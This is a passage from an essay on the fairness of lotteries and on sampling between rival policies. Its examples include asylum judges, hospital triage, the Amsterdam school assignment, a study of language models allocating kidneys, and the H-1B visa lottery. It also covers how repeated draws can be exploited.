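Peters tests it with a calculation in which people expect a 60/40 split on some issue but don't yet know whether the majority will be right. They score each arrangement by the number of cases out of 100 in which it gives the just result. The last column adds the case in which majorities are right 60% of the time.

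| Arrangement | Majority right | Majority wrong | Average if both are equally likely | Average if majorities are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's rule for everyone | 100 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Checkerboard in proportion to support | 60 | 40 | 50 | 52 |

If the majority is as likely to be wrong as right, hedging produces no more justice on average than a single rule. Peters suggests that people might expect democratic debate to make majorities right more often than not, which would favour a single rule. They might also worry that a guaranteed share would give each side less reason to persuade the other.

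The checkerboard does avoid the worst case. Someone who badly wants to prevent 100 injustices might accept a worse average to be sure of having only 40 or 60. Peters calls this kind of risk aversion irrational, but it doesn't seem obviously irrational to prefer a guarantee when a mistake could affect everybody for years.

Peters's stronger reply uses his own account of justice. If everyone under a checkerboard is treated as they are for an irrelevant reason, none of the results is fully just, and both of the checkerboard's scores fall to zero. He concedes that this depends on counting instances. Someone who measures the total amount of injustice could still prefer the checkerboard, because the right result for a bad reason is probably less unjust than the wrong result for a bad reason.

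The comparison with prisoners also assumes a scarcity that the platform doesn't face. If the rescuers' boat has room for ten people and there are twenty prisoners, ten must stay behind. The platform doesn't have to remove 60 jokes and keep 40, because it could keep them all. A legislator in the minority may have to settle for half of what she wants because she lacks the votes to get everything. But the designer who sets the lottery's probabilities could choose any policy, so she can't defend the lottery by saying that nothing better was available.

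Besson doubts that a compromise respects both camps if it produces a position that nobody held beforehand, which challenges one possible defence of sampling. When people disagree because at least one side is mistaken, each side may also think the mixture leads away from the right answer. But Besson admits that people can reasonably prefer a flawed compromise to having no rule. That could justify sampling temporarily, for instance on a new platform until its users have had time to discuss a better rule.

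### A random line and a birthday line

If checkerboard laws are objectionable because they depend on birthdays, a lottery might be better. The birth-year law gives a woman born in an even year no chance of a legal abortion, whereas a lottery could give every woman a 50% chance. On Diamond's view, the lottery is an improvement because it excludes nobody from the start.

A public lottery also makes favouritism much harder. Splitting people by odd and even birth years is fairly harmless, but a legislature that splits them by postcode or surname could choose a line that protects its own supporters. Harsanyi's impartial observer would still see no difference between a lottery and a neutral split by birth year, because before she knows who she will be, either gives her a 50% chance of being on the favoured side.

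The birthday line has an advantage too, because people know in advance what the law allows them to do and can check whether officials have followed it. If the platform draws for every decision, users can't learn which jokes are allowed even by studying past decisions. Drawing once per person helps only if the platform tells people the result. Engineers often assign users to groups through a calculation based on their account numbers. This always puts the same account in the same group, much as a birthday line would, but users don't know which group they are in.

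Peters considers a lottery that gives every woman who wants an abortion a 50% chance of being allowed to have one. He says that whether it treats women equally depends on whether we count the chance (ex ante) or the actual permission (ex post) as the treatment. Similarly, the platform's two users had equal chances, but only one of them still has her joke on the site.

For Peters, treating everybody alike ex post isn't enough either. He imagines a law that allows each woman exactly one abortion, as a compromise between people who think abortion is always permissible and people who think it never is. Even if all women wanted the same number of abortions, the law would rely on two contradictory principles in every woman's case, and at least one of them must be wrong.

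This argument seems too strong if applied to every compromise. Policy C, which hides demeaning jokes behind a warning, also gives neither camp all it wants, but there is an independent case for it because it lets readers decide for themselves what to see. Peters allows for something similar when he notes that the middle position might happen to be correct. A compromise should therefore be judged by whether anyone can defend it as a rule for reasons other than that it divides the result between two camps.

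A fair draw therefore corrects some faults of a birthday line, but it leaves open Marmor's question of whether there is a good reason to have an arbitrary line at all. Peters agrees that birth years or lotteries can be a just way to distribute scarce things such as radio frequencies or exemptions from military service; in those cases, the shortage is the reason for the line.

### Asylum cases and the luck of the draw

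The US asylum system shows what a separate draw for each person can look like. Applicants must show that they face persecution for reasons such as their religion or political opinions. All immigration judges apply the same statute, and courts generally assign cases to them without regard to the cases' merits. But the judges grant asylum at very different rates.

Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag documented these differences in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). They analysed about 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who are the first to hear many claims, and about 140,000 by immigration judges, as well as decisions on appeal. To compare similar cases, they grouped applicants by nationality within the same office or court, and focused on 15 countries that produced many successful claims.

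In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers accepted no Chinese applicants and others accepted as many as 68%. Nationwide, female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%.

Small differences in grant rates can arise by luck even when judges apply identical standards. If a judge hears 100 cases and each has a 40% chance of success, her grant rate will typically differ from 40% by about five percentage points. Luck could therefore explain rates of 37% and 45%, but it can't plausibly explain the two Miami judges' rates of 5% and 88%. If those two judges had heard the same Colombian cases and kept these rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them.

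Judges may still receive different kinds of cases, for example if one hears more applicants without lawyers. The US Government Accountability Office (2016), in *Asylum*, used statistical models to adjust for such differences in cases from 2007 to 2014. It estimated that a typical applicant's chance of success could vary between judges by 47 percentage points if she applied on her own initiative, and by 57 points if she applied as a defence against deportation. These figures may not match today's grant rates, but they confirm that the differences between judges were not just the result of different caseloads.

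The studies are less clear about why the judges differed. One judge may read the law more strictly than another or demand more evidence before believing a frightened witness. If she does this consistently, she is in effect following a different policy, even if it is unwritten. A judge whose decisions are noisy, by contrast, might grant a case on Monday that she would deny on Thursday, and she wouldn't defend the difference if someone pointed it out.

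Grant rates can't fully separate careful judgment from chance. A judge who carefully chooses half of her cases to grant has the same rate as one who tosses a coin. Two careful judges can also have the same rate while granting different cases, so comparing rates may understate how much they disagree.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny a case if they had granted the previous one. No reasonable policy would make one applicant's result depend on the previous applicant's, so this effect is part of the noise. But it is far smaller than the gaps between judges, which suggests that much of the variation comes from stable differences in how they decide.

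Policy differences and noise need different remedies. More time, better records or a second opinion can reduce noise without settling any disagreement about the law. If judges disagree about how much proof the law requires, someone has to decide which standard should apply, and averaging their opinions would hide that choice.

The asylum system isn't an exact model of proportional sampling, because nobody chose the judges to match the public's views. But choosing them that way wouldn't obviously make the system fairer. Suppose 60% of voters wanted a strict standard and 40% a lenient one, and the government appointed judges in those proportions. Voters could then say that the court represented them. But an applicant who lost before a strict judge and would have won before a lenient one would still have the same complaint.

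Random assignment is sensible if all the judges follow the same policy. It stops applicants and officials from choosing a favourable judge, and it affects only who applies the rule. In the terms used earlier, it's randomness inside a policy. If the judges follow different policies, it also determines which rule the applicant has to satisfy.

### Equal claims and rival principles

When the organiser tosses a coin for the concert ticket, she can honestly tell Ben that his claim was as good as Ann's, but there was only one ticket and he lost the toss. She can apply the same principle to both of them.

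The platform can't explain its decision to the first user in the same way. If it tells her that her joke came down because it was demeaning, she can point to the identical joke that stayed up. The full explanation is that the die picked R for her and K for the other user. That explains how the platform reached its decision, but it isn't a reason to think that her joke should be removed. (Laws that require platforms to give reasons make this problem practical as well as moral.)

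The asylum applicant is in a similar position. The United States doesn't limit asylum to a fixed number of people, so granting one claim doesn't take a place from another applicant. If two applicants have the same case, a court can grant both claims or deny both. A lottery that assigns them to judges with different standards therefore doesn't divide anything scarce between the two applicants.

K's supporters may still have a claim to influence the platform's rules, and a platform that always ignores them may treat them unfairly. But their claim concerns how the platform chooses a policy, and the platform can give them more influence over that choice without holding one user to a rule that it doesn't apply to her neighbour. The organiser needs to toss a coin only because she has one concert ticket for Ann and Ben, whereas the platform can already treat the two jokes alike.

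## Scarce treatments and places: lotteries among people and lotteries among rules

A hospital that runs short of a treatment, like the concert organiser, can't give everyone what they need. Like the platform, it may also face disagreement, in this case among its doctors about how to choose between patients. It can draw lots among patients to handle the shortage, under a rule it has already chosen, or draw lots among the rules to handle the disagreement.

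### Five patients and two treatments

Suppose five patients need a treatment and the hospital has enough for two of them. The doctors agree on these estimates:

| Patient | Chance of surviving with treatment | Chance of surviving without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95% | 60% |
| Bilal | 35% | 5% |
| Carla | 85% | 25% |
| Dan | 80% | 30% |
| Eva | 60% | 50% |

A third of the doctors want to treat the patients with the best prognosis, meaning those most likely to survive with treatment. Another third want to treat the worst off, meaning those least likely to survive without it. The rest want to give all five patients equal chances by drawing two names from a hat.

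The table below shows each patient's chance of treatment. The last column gives the average number of extra survivors compared with treating nobody.

| Procedure | Ada | Bilal | Carla | Dan | Eva | Extra survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prognosis | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| Worst off | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Equal chances | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.74 |
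| Draw one rule for both treatments | 47% | 47% | 80% | 13% | 13% | 0.86 |
| Draw a rule for each treatment | 65% | 65% | 41% | 14% | 14% | 0.76 |
| Best prognosis, with a lottery for ties | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 0.97 |

Carla has the most to gain from treatment, and both of the rules that rank patients would treat her. But if the hospital draws a new rule for each treatment, she goes untreated 59% of the time. She comes second under both rules, so when the hospital draws best prognosis for one treatment and worst off for the other, the treatments go to Ada and Bilal. Neither rule on its own would choose that pair, but the pair is treated a third of the time. As a result, this procedure saves hardly more lives than choosing patients at random.

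In the last row, the hospital has committed to best prognosis. Its doctors don't trust their estimates enough to separate 95% from 80%, so they treat everyone at 80% or above as tied and draw two names from Ada, Carla and Dan. This saves slightly more lives than the strict version only because Ada, who would probably survive anyway, gets the treatment less often. If Dan loses, the hospital can give him the same explanation that the concert organiser can give Ben. Bilal knows which rule the hospital used and can still argue that it is wrong.

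### When both rules prefer the patient who loses

The equal-chances rule doesn't rank anybody, so we can leave it aside for now. The other two rules both rank Carla above Dan. Could a hospital that samples between them treat Dan and turn Carla away?

Suppose a lottery draws a rule for each treatment and gives the treatment to that rule's first choice among the patients still waiting. Dan can't get a treatment while Carla is waiting, because neither rule ranks him above her. The same argument works for any number of patients, treatments and rules, as long as every rule ranks all the patients.

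This protection disappears if the hospital draws a separate rule for each patient. Suppose an AI system reads the files one at a time. For each file, it draws one of the two rules with equal probability and uses it to score the patient's priority. The score is the patient's chance of surviving with treatment under best prognosis, or of dying without it under worst off. Carla scores 85 under best prognosis and 75 under worst off, while Dan scores 80 and 70. If the system judges Carla by worst off and Dan by best prognosis, Dan is ahead by 80 to 75, even though Carla scores higher than he does under either rule.

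When this happens, Carla loses her place if only one treatment is left for her and Dan. Ada scores 95 under best prognosis, Bilal scores 95 under worst off, and otherwise both score too low to compete. Half the time, exactly one of them scores 95 and takes a treatment, leaving one for Carla and Dan. Dan outscores Carla in a quarter of those cases, so the system treats him instead of her one time in eight, although both rules rank her higher.

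Even drawing a rule for each treatment can produce a bad group of patients. Suppose each rule's supporters judge a pair by adding up the two patients' scores. Carla and Dan total 165 under best prognosis and 145 under worst off, while Ada and Bilal total 130 and 135. Supporters of both rules would rather treat Carla and Dan, but sampling between the two rules selects Ada and Bilal half the time.

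### A weighted lottery for a COVID-19 drug

Some hospitals have used lotteries to decide which patients get a scarce treatment. In December 2021, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a system of 35 hospitals, learned that it would receive 450 courses of tixagevimab with cilgavimab, an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems against COVID-19. More than 200,000 of the system's patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee designed the lottery in two weeks.

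The committee rejected two common methods, first-come-first-served and referral by doctors, because it expected both to favour people who already had good access to care. It first limited the lottery to the 10,834 patients with the most severe immune problems, which still left 24 people for every course of treatment. The 1,800 of them who lived in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, according to an index of education, employment, housing and poverty, got two entries, and everyone else got one. The committee reasoned that people in these neighbourhoods were more likely to catch and spread the virus and to belong to groups with high death rates.

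The lottery had 12,634 entries for 450 courses of treatment, so people had a chance of about 3.6% with one entry and 7.1% with two. Residents of disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 29.1% of the courses, compared with an average of 16.6% in simulations of an unweighted lottery. A team that didn't know the patients' identities ran the draw with a random number generator while two of its members checked the procedure. The hospitals repeated the lottery about every two weeks as new supplies arrived, and everyone in the group eventually got an offer.

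But an offer often didn't lead to treatment. Of the first 450 winners, only 125 received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 didn't answer repeated calls, and 46 were found to be ineligible at that point. Among the winners, 29.4% of white patients but only 7.3% of Black patients (3 of 41) received the drug. The lottery gave disadvantaged patients more offers, but offers alone couldn't overcome distrust, unfamiliarity with the drug, or the cost of the injection.

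The Pittsburgh scheme combines principles that could have conflicted. Medical need determines who can enter the lottery, disadvantage determines how many entries each patient gets, and a random draw picks the winners. The committee made these choices once and applied the same rule to every patient, including those who lost.

Other institutions combined the principles differently. *Implementation of an Approach to Equitable Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies* suggests narrowing the eligibility criteria until the number of patients roughly matches the supply, which leaves less for a lottery to decide. Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) found in *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* that 37 US states used some index of disadvantage by the end of March 2021, though the indices differed. Guidelines for rationing ventilators also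 differed on how to break ties. New York's 2015 guidelines called for a random choice among adults with equal priority, while a model policy written at the University of Pittsburgh in 2020 favoured younger patients and used a lottery only if a tie remained.

A hospital facing such disagreement could pick a guideline at random for each ventilator. But as the example of the five patients shows, it might then pass over somebody whom every guideline, applied consistently, would have treated.

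### One lottery number or a new one for each school

Even when everyone accepts the same rule, it matters where in the process chance is used. Amsterdam learned this when it changed how it assigns children to secondary schools.

In 2015 the city started using an algorithm called *deferred acceptance*. Pupils rank the schools, and each pupil first applies to her favourite. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with priority (for example, because a sibling already goes there), fills its other places by lottery number and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, where they may displace pupils it had provisionally kept. This continues until no school rejects anyone else. Pupils do best by ranking schools honestly, because being rejected by one school doesn't hurt their chances at the next.

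The city could give each pupil one lottery number for all schools or a new number at each school. With one number, a pupil who misses a place at her favourite school because of a bad number has the same bad number at her second choice, while separate numbers give her a fresh chance there. *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice* (de Haan, Gautier and colleagues, 2015) reports that the school boards chose separate numbers because this spread the "pain" of the shortage more equally.

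Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015), in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*, simulated both versions 1,000 times with the lists that 7,510 pupils had submitted:

| Result for the pupil | New number at each school | One number for all schools |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| One of the top three | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Outside the top five | 1.5% | 2.6% |
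| Random placement after the list ran out | 0.9% | 1.6% |

One number gets more pupils into their favourite school but also leaves more with a school they ranked very low, so the boards' choice was reasonable if they cared most about the unluckiest pupils.

However, separate numbers meant that some pupils could have got better places by swapping, which upset many parents. Gautier and colleagues found that swaps could have moved 739 pupils to schools they preferred, including 614 to their first choice.

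Their example has three pupils, Henk, Piet and Kees, and three schools with one place each:

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henk | A | B | C |
| Piet | A | C | B |
| Kees | B | A | C |

Suppose the lottery at school A ranks Kees first, Piet second and Henk third, while the lottery at school B ranks Piet first, Henk second and Kees third. Henk and Piet apply to A, and Kees applies to B. Piet beats Henk at A, so Henk applies to B and displaces Kees. Kees then applies to A and displaces Piet, who ends up at school C. Henk is now at B and Kees is at A, but each would prefer the other's place.

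The swap would help both Henk and Kees, but it would put Henk in A ahead of Piet, who also wanted A and had a better number there. Allowing swaps would also reward dishonest lists. If Piet had falsely ranked B second, he would have beaten Henk to the place there and could then have swapped with Kees to get into A. The city could therefore no longer tell families that honest lists were best.

If each pupil has one lottery number that all schools use, and there are no priority rules, no group of pupils can gain by swapping places. The algorithm then gives the same result as letting pupils choose in the order of their numbers. In any group that might want to swap, the pupil with the best number chose first, so she would already have taken any of the others' places that she preferred to her own.

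The school boards' association, OSVO (2015), told parents that their wish to swap was understandable but that swapping would be unfair. The dispute went to court. According to *Position paper voor aangepaste matching*, the judge understood the reason for the ban, but it was hard to explain to parents and pupils. Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2016) report in *Eerste analyse matching en loting vo Amsterdam 2016* that in 2016 the city kept deferred acceptance but gave each pupil one lottery number for all schools.

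The measured difference in welfare was small. De Haan and colleagues had asked pupils applying to the pre-university track in 2013 to rate schools, with 100 points for their favourite. In simulations, the average pupil got a school worth 93.8 points with one lottery number for all schools and 93.4 with a separate number for each school. About a third of these pupils hadn't answered the survey, so the researchers estimated their preferences from those of similar applicants.

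Both versions use randomness inside a policy, since every pupil faces the same priorities and algorithm. But separate draws can still combine into a result that the people involved want to undo, much as separate draws of the triage rule produced the pair Ada and Bilal.

### When one score decides everywhere

Amsterdam's single number also made bad luck more persistent. A scoring system that many institutions share has a similar effect, and the best argument for using more chance is based on this effect.

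Suppose 100 people apply to three employers, each of which can interview 20. If all three buy the same scoring software, they interview the same 20 people and the other 80 get no interviews. If the software underestimates somebody, she can't make up for it by applying elsewhere. Three managers who read the applications separately are unlikely to all make the same mistake about her.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman raised this concern in 2022. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) develops it into an argument for lotteries. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite a report that more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies use the same hiring vendor. They also worry that a small initial advantage can keep growing over a series of decisions. For example, someone who gets good medical care early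 may look like a better candidate for scarce treatment later.

A partial lottery helps somewhat. Suppose each employer interviews the top ten applicants and draws its other ten interviews from the next 20 people on the list. Each of those 20 has a 50% chance with each employer, so only one in eight gets no interview from any of the three. The number of people with no interview falls from 80 to 72.5 on average. This works only if the employers draw separately. If they all used the same lottery number for each applicant, the same ten people would win every time and 80 would again get no interview.

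The remedy still leaves the 70 lowest-scoring people in the example without an interview, even if the software is wrong about some of them. A lottery among all 100 would reduce that number to about 51, but employers would interview many people who were unlikely to get the job. Employers could also reduce repeated rejection without using chance, by choosing criteria that fit their own jobs instead of buying the same score.

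### Why a lottery over predictions is still one policy

Jain and colleagues begin with Broome's view that a lottery can partly satisfy the claims of people who lose. From it they derive two conditions for a fair allocation, both of which a weighted lottery meets: people with stronger claims must have better chances, and everybody with a claim must have some chance.

But they accept an objection to applying these conditions to everyone. If one patient had a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and another had a 1% chance, a weighted lottery that gave the kidney to the second would seem very unfair to the first. They therefore also allow partial lotteries, which give some places to the strongest candidates outright and randomize only among people close to the cut-off. In one simulation, giving up about 2% of expected benefit reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%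 when there were at least three decision-makers.

Their other argument is that scores are uncertain. The same kind of model, trained on slightly different data, may rank some people very differently. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models, each on a random half of the available data, to predict which unemployed people in Switzerland would still be out of work after a year. They assumed that a job programme had places for a quarter of these people. Anyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place. The remaining places went by lottery, with each person weighted by the share of models that had put her in the top quarter.

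They then checked how many of the people selected had in fact stayed unemployed for at least a year:

| Type of model | Share of places filled by lottery | Correct selections with the lottery | Correct selections without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 61.5% | 62.9% |

For comparison, 44% of everyone in the data stayed unemployed that long. The lottery barely worsened the results with the two steadier types of model, because their scores couldn't reliably separate the people near the cut-off anyway. With decision trees, whose predictions varied more, it worsened them by 1.4 percentage points.

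This method differs from sampling among rival policies because its 11 models all estimate the answer to the same factual question, and their estimates differ only because each model was built from different data. Better data would shrink both the differences and the lottery. In contrast, supporters of best prognosis and worst off would still disagree if they knew exactly who would survive. The job programme has also already decided whom it wants to help, and it applies the same published procedure to every applicant.

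The line is less clear where Jain and colleagues discuss uncertainty about what should count as a claim. People may disagree about that for moral reasons, and better data won't settle it. Even then, a hospital can borrow the idea of first serving the people on whom all the models agree. It could treat anyone whom both the best-prognosis rule and the worst-off rule would select, then draw lots among the patients whom only one rule would select. Carla would be certain to get a treatment, and Ada and Bilal would each have a 50% chance of getting the other one.

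For these five patients, that gives the same chances as tossing a coin between the two rules and applying the winner to both treatments. But the hospital can commit publicly to "treat those on whom both rules agree, then draw lots" as its rule for everyone, and people can judge whether it is a good one. Drawing a new rule for each treatment would be harder to defend, because it can leave Carla out.

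Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their recommendation of lotteries because a court has to judge each defendant separately. The same reason rules out lotteries for moderating jokes on the platform. If a moderation system keeps removing one user's posts by mistake, she needs a way to get the mistake corrected, not just a 40% chance that her next post stays up.

### Language models choosing between kidney patients

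If many hospitals asked the same language model for advice, it could become a shared scoring system of this kind. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, on simplified cases in which two patients need the same kidney. It compared the models' choices with those people had made in the same cases in earlier studies.

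One test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The researchers ran each model through the whole set 60 times with its usual randomness on. People went against the more common choice in 17.3% of their answers, which is close to the average split of 83 to 17 in the kidney data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used. For the models with reported figures, the share was between 0.2% and 6.2%.

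In another test, each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. People tended to put age first, but they made exceptions when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Some models followed much cruder rules. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always chose a light drinker over a heavy one. If a 30-year-old heavy drinker and a 70-year-old light drinker needed the same kidney, who got it would depend on which model the hospital used. Each model is consistent, but patients at different hospitals would face different rules that nobody had openly chosen.

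Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first test with a coin flip as a third option. People used it fairly often across all the cases, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, though much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways of declining to choose, such as saying that both patients deserved the kidney or that more information was needed. This changed some models' behaviour a little, but the models still rarely declined to choose.

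A low rate of coin flips isn't always a fault. A model that follows a clear rule doesn't need a coin when the rule favours one patient, and some people may have chosen the coin to avoid responsibility for the decision. But if two patients have equal claims, a model that always picks one of them must be relying on something that shouldn't matter.

Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. None of the four had used the coin before training, but all of them did afterwards. With the coin available, the best of these models predicted 65.8% of the choices, up from 45.2% before training. However, more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

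These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The cases also leave out medical compatibility and other factors that matter in real transplants. Still, a hospital doesn't need a model that flips coins as often as people do, because it can define a tie in writing, have the model report when two patients meet that definition, and leave the draw to a random number generator that people can check, as the Pittsburgh hospitals did.

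## How repeated draws can be exploited

In the Pittsburgh drug lottery, a patient had one or two entries depending on her address, and she couldn't get another by asking again. A platform that draws a policy for each post does let users try again. If it draws R (remove demeaning jokes) and removes a joke, the user can repost it, and the next draw may be K (keep them unless they threaten someone).

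Gibbard's theorem singles out random dictatorship as a rule under which nobody gains by lying when the platform asks users which policy they want. The theorem covers only votes, so a user can still gain by sending the same case through the lottery twice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a strategyproof rule as working as if each person picked her favourite from a menu of possible system behaviours. The menu depends only on what other people report, so she cannot add to it by changing her own report. Posting again does add to it, because it gives her two chances of K instead of one.

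They also take the mix of queries as given when they prove that drawing a policy for each decision gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one policy once. They mention that developers may not know this mix. If people resubmit jokes that were removed, the mix also depends on the draws, because each removal leads to another query.

### The retry formula

Let *p* be the probability that a draw picks the lenient policy. If the draws are independent, *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

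1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With a 40% chance of K, five tries all fail with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the joke stays up about 92% of the time. Even a small chance of leniency grows quickly:

| Chance of the lenient policy per draw | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | Almost 100% |
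| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

Suppose half of the users accept the first decision and the other half try up to five times. About 66% of the jokes then stay on the platform, compared with 40% if everyone accepted the first decision, even though the system still draws R 60% of the time and support for R hasn't changed.

Trying again is worthwhile if 40% of the joke's value to the user exceeds the value of the time and any money another try takes. A failed try doesn't change this calculation, because the next draw has the same odds, so a user who finds one retry worthwhile will keep going until she succeeds, which takes 2.5 tries on average. Retries favour people with time to spare or, if the platform charges for them, people with money, and neither is related to how many users support K.

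Outcomes can also drift toward removal. If the platform draws again whenever somebody reports a post, R's supporters can keep reporting a joke until it comes down, and it has only a 1% chance of surviving five reports. The direction of the drift depends on who can trigger a new draw and who can stop once they like the result.

The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that samples between a strict and a lenient policy. Repeated requests raise the chance of getting at least one lenient answer, and one may be enough, because the chatbot can't take it back.

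### Why a stricter draw doesn't solve the problem

The platform could compensate for retries by making each draw stricter, but this would penalize users who don't exploit them. If everybody tried five times, a 9.7% chance of K per draw would keep 40% of the jokes up. A user who accepted the first decision would then have a 9.7% chance of keeping a joke up instead of 40%.

Scientific conferences have a similar problem. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who can send a paper to a prestigious conference or publish it immediately somewhere less attractive. Reviewers make mistakes, and authors can resubmit rejected papers. If authors know how good their papers are, they learn nothing from a rejection, so they either never submit a paper or keep submitting it until the conference accepts it.

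Suppose the prestigious conference is worth five times as much as the alternative, and each round of delay reduces the value of acceptance by 30%. Authors then do better to keep resubmitting any paper with more than about a 7% chance of acceptance per round. Every paper they submit eventually gets in, although the conference rejects many in each round. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the conference's official standard and the quality of the weakest papers authors submit the *resubmission gap*. It grows with the conference's prestige, the authors' patience and the reviewers' inaccuracy.

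Real authors are less certain about their work than the simple model assumes, and some give up after bad reviews. The model may fit the platform better than it fits science, because a removal under R reflects only the roll of a die and gives the user no reason to think less of her joke.

### The H-1B visa lottery

The US H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialized knowledge and normally a degree. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. When demand exceeds these limits, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery. The lottery is randomness within a single policy, since the same rule applies to every applicant, but the retry formula still applies.

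In 2020, USCIS began asking employers for a short electronic registration for each worker, with a fee of $10, and drawing among the registrations. Several employers could register the same person, and each registration was a separate entry. DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), a rule from the Department of Homeland Security, gives these counts of eligible registrations:

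| Fiscal year | For people with one registration | For people with several | Share for people with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 241,299 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 211,304 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 309,241 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 350,103 | 408,891 | 54% |

For 2024, USCIS selected 188,400 registrations, about a quarter of the eligible ones, so someone with one registration had about a 25% chance. People with more than one had about four on average, and four registrations gave a chance of roughly 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If USCIS had selected the same number of people but given everyone an equal chance, that chance would have been about one in three.

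The law allowed a person to have several registrations, and some people had several genuine job offers, so multiple registrations didn't prove fraud. DHS was concerned that some companies were working together to improve a worker's odds, or registering people they might never hire. It also recognized that falling odds could lead to more multiple registrations. Each extra entry lowers everyone else's chances, which gives them a reason to add entries too.

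In March 2024, USCIS started drawing among people instead of registrations. Each person now counted once, however many employers registered her, so extra registrations no longer raised her chance of being picked. If the lottery picked her, all of those employers could apply for her visa, and she could choose among them. To recognize duplicates, DHS required a passport or travel document for each person and allowed only one document per person.

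USCIS (2024) published figures for the lotteries before and after the change:

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 446,000 | About 442,000 |
| Eligible registrations | 758,994 | 470,342 |
| Registrations per person | 1.70 | 1.06 |

Almost as many people took part as before, so nearly all of the decrease came from people submitting fewer extra entries. USCIS also partly credited its fraud investigations, but the new rule had removed the main reason to add entries.

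DHS changed the rule again with its *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), in effect since February 2026. A person still counts only once towards the limit but now gets between one and four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels her offered salary reaches for her occupation and area. The lottery of March 2026 was the first to work this way, according to National Law Review's *USCIS Completes Fiscal Year 2027 H-1B Lottery* (2026).

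*USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap*, from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports a preliminary count of 211,600 registrations, down 38.5% from the year before. Only 17.7% of the selected registrations were in the lowest wage category. The weighting may explain only part of the drop in registrations, because a presidential proclamation in September 2025 had also restricted the entry of certain foreign workers.

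More registrations still don't give a person more chances, but the weights give employers a new reason to misreport. The same salary can reach a higher wage level in a cheaper city or under a different job title. DHS therefore had to respond to concerns that employers would manipulate wages, occupation codes and job locations. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee of honesty for random dictatorship doesn't cover this kind of lottery, because the guarantee requires weights that don't depend on what people report.

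### Choosing a judge

Litigants can gain from new draws too. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and as the asylum cases showed, judges can differ enormously. If a plaintiff can drop her case when she gets a strict judge and file it again, she gets another draw, like the user who reposts a joke.

Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits how often a plaintiff can drop a suit and refile it to get a different judge. She can usually drop it without the court's permission if the other side hasn't yet responded, but doing this a second time with the same claim generally counts as losing the case. That still gives her two draws. If 40% of the judges are lenient, she has a 64% chance of getting a lenient one. Some courts prevent the second draw by sending a refiled case back to the first judge.

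In 2022, lawyers challenging an Alabama law on medical treatment for transgender minors dropped two suits after both had gone to the same judge. Some of the lawyers filed a new suit within days, with different plaintiffs. That suit also went to the same judge, and a three-judge panel later found that 11 of the lawyers had tried to get around the random assignment of cases.

A litigant can sometimes choose her judge directly, so she doesn't need a second draw. Some federal courthouses have only one judge, so anyone who files there knows who will decide the case. In 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended that when a suit seeks to block a government policy, the district pick a judge at random from all its judges. Plaintiffs can often still choose between districts, though.

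### The money pump

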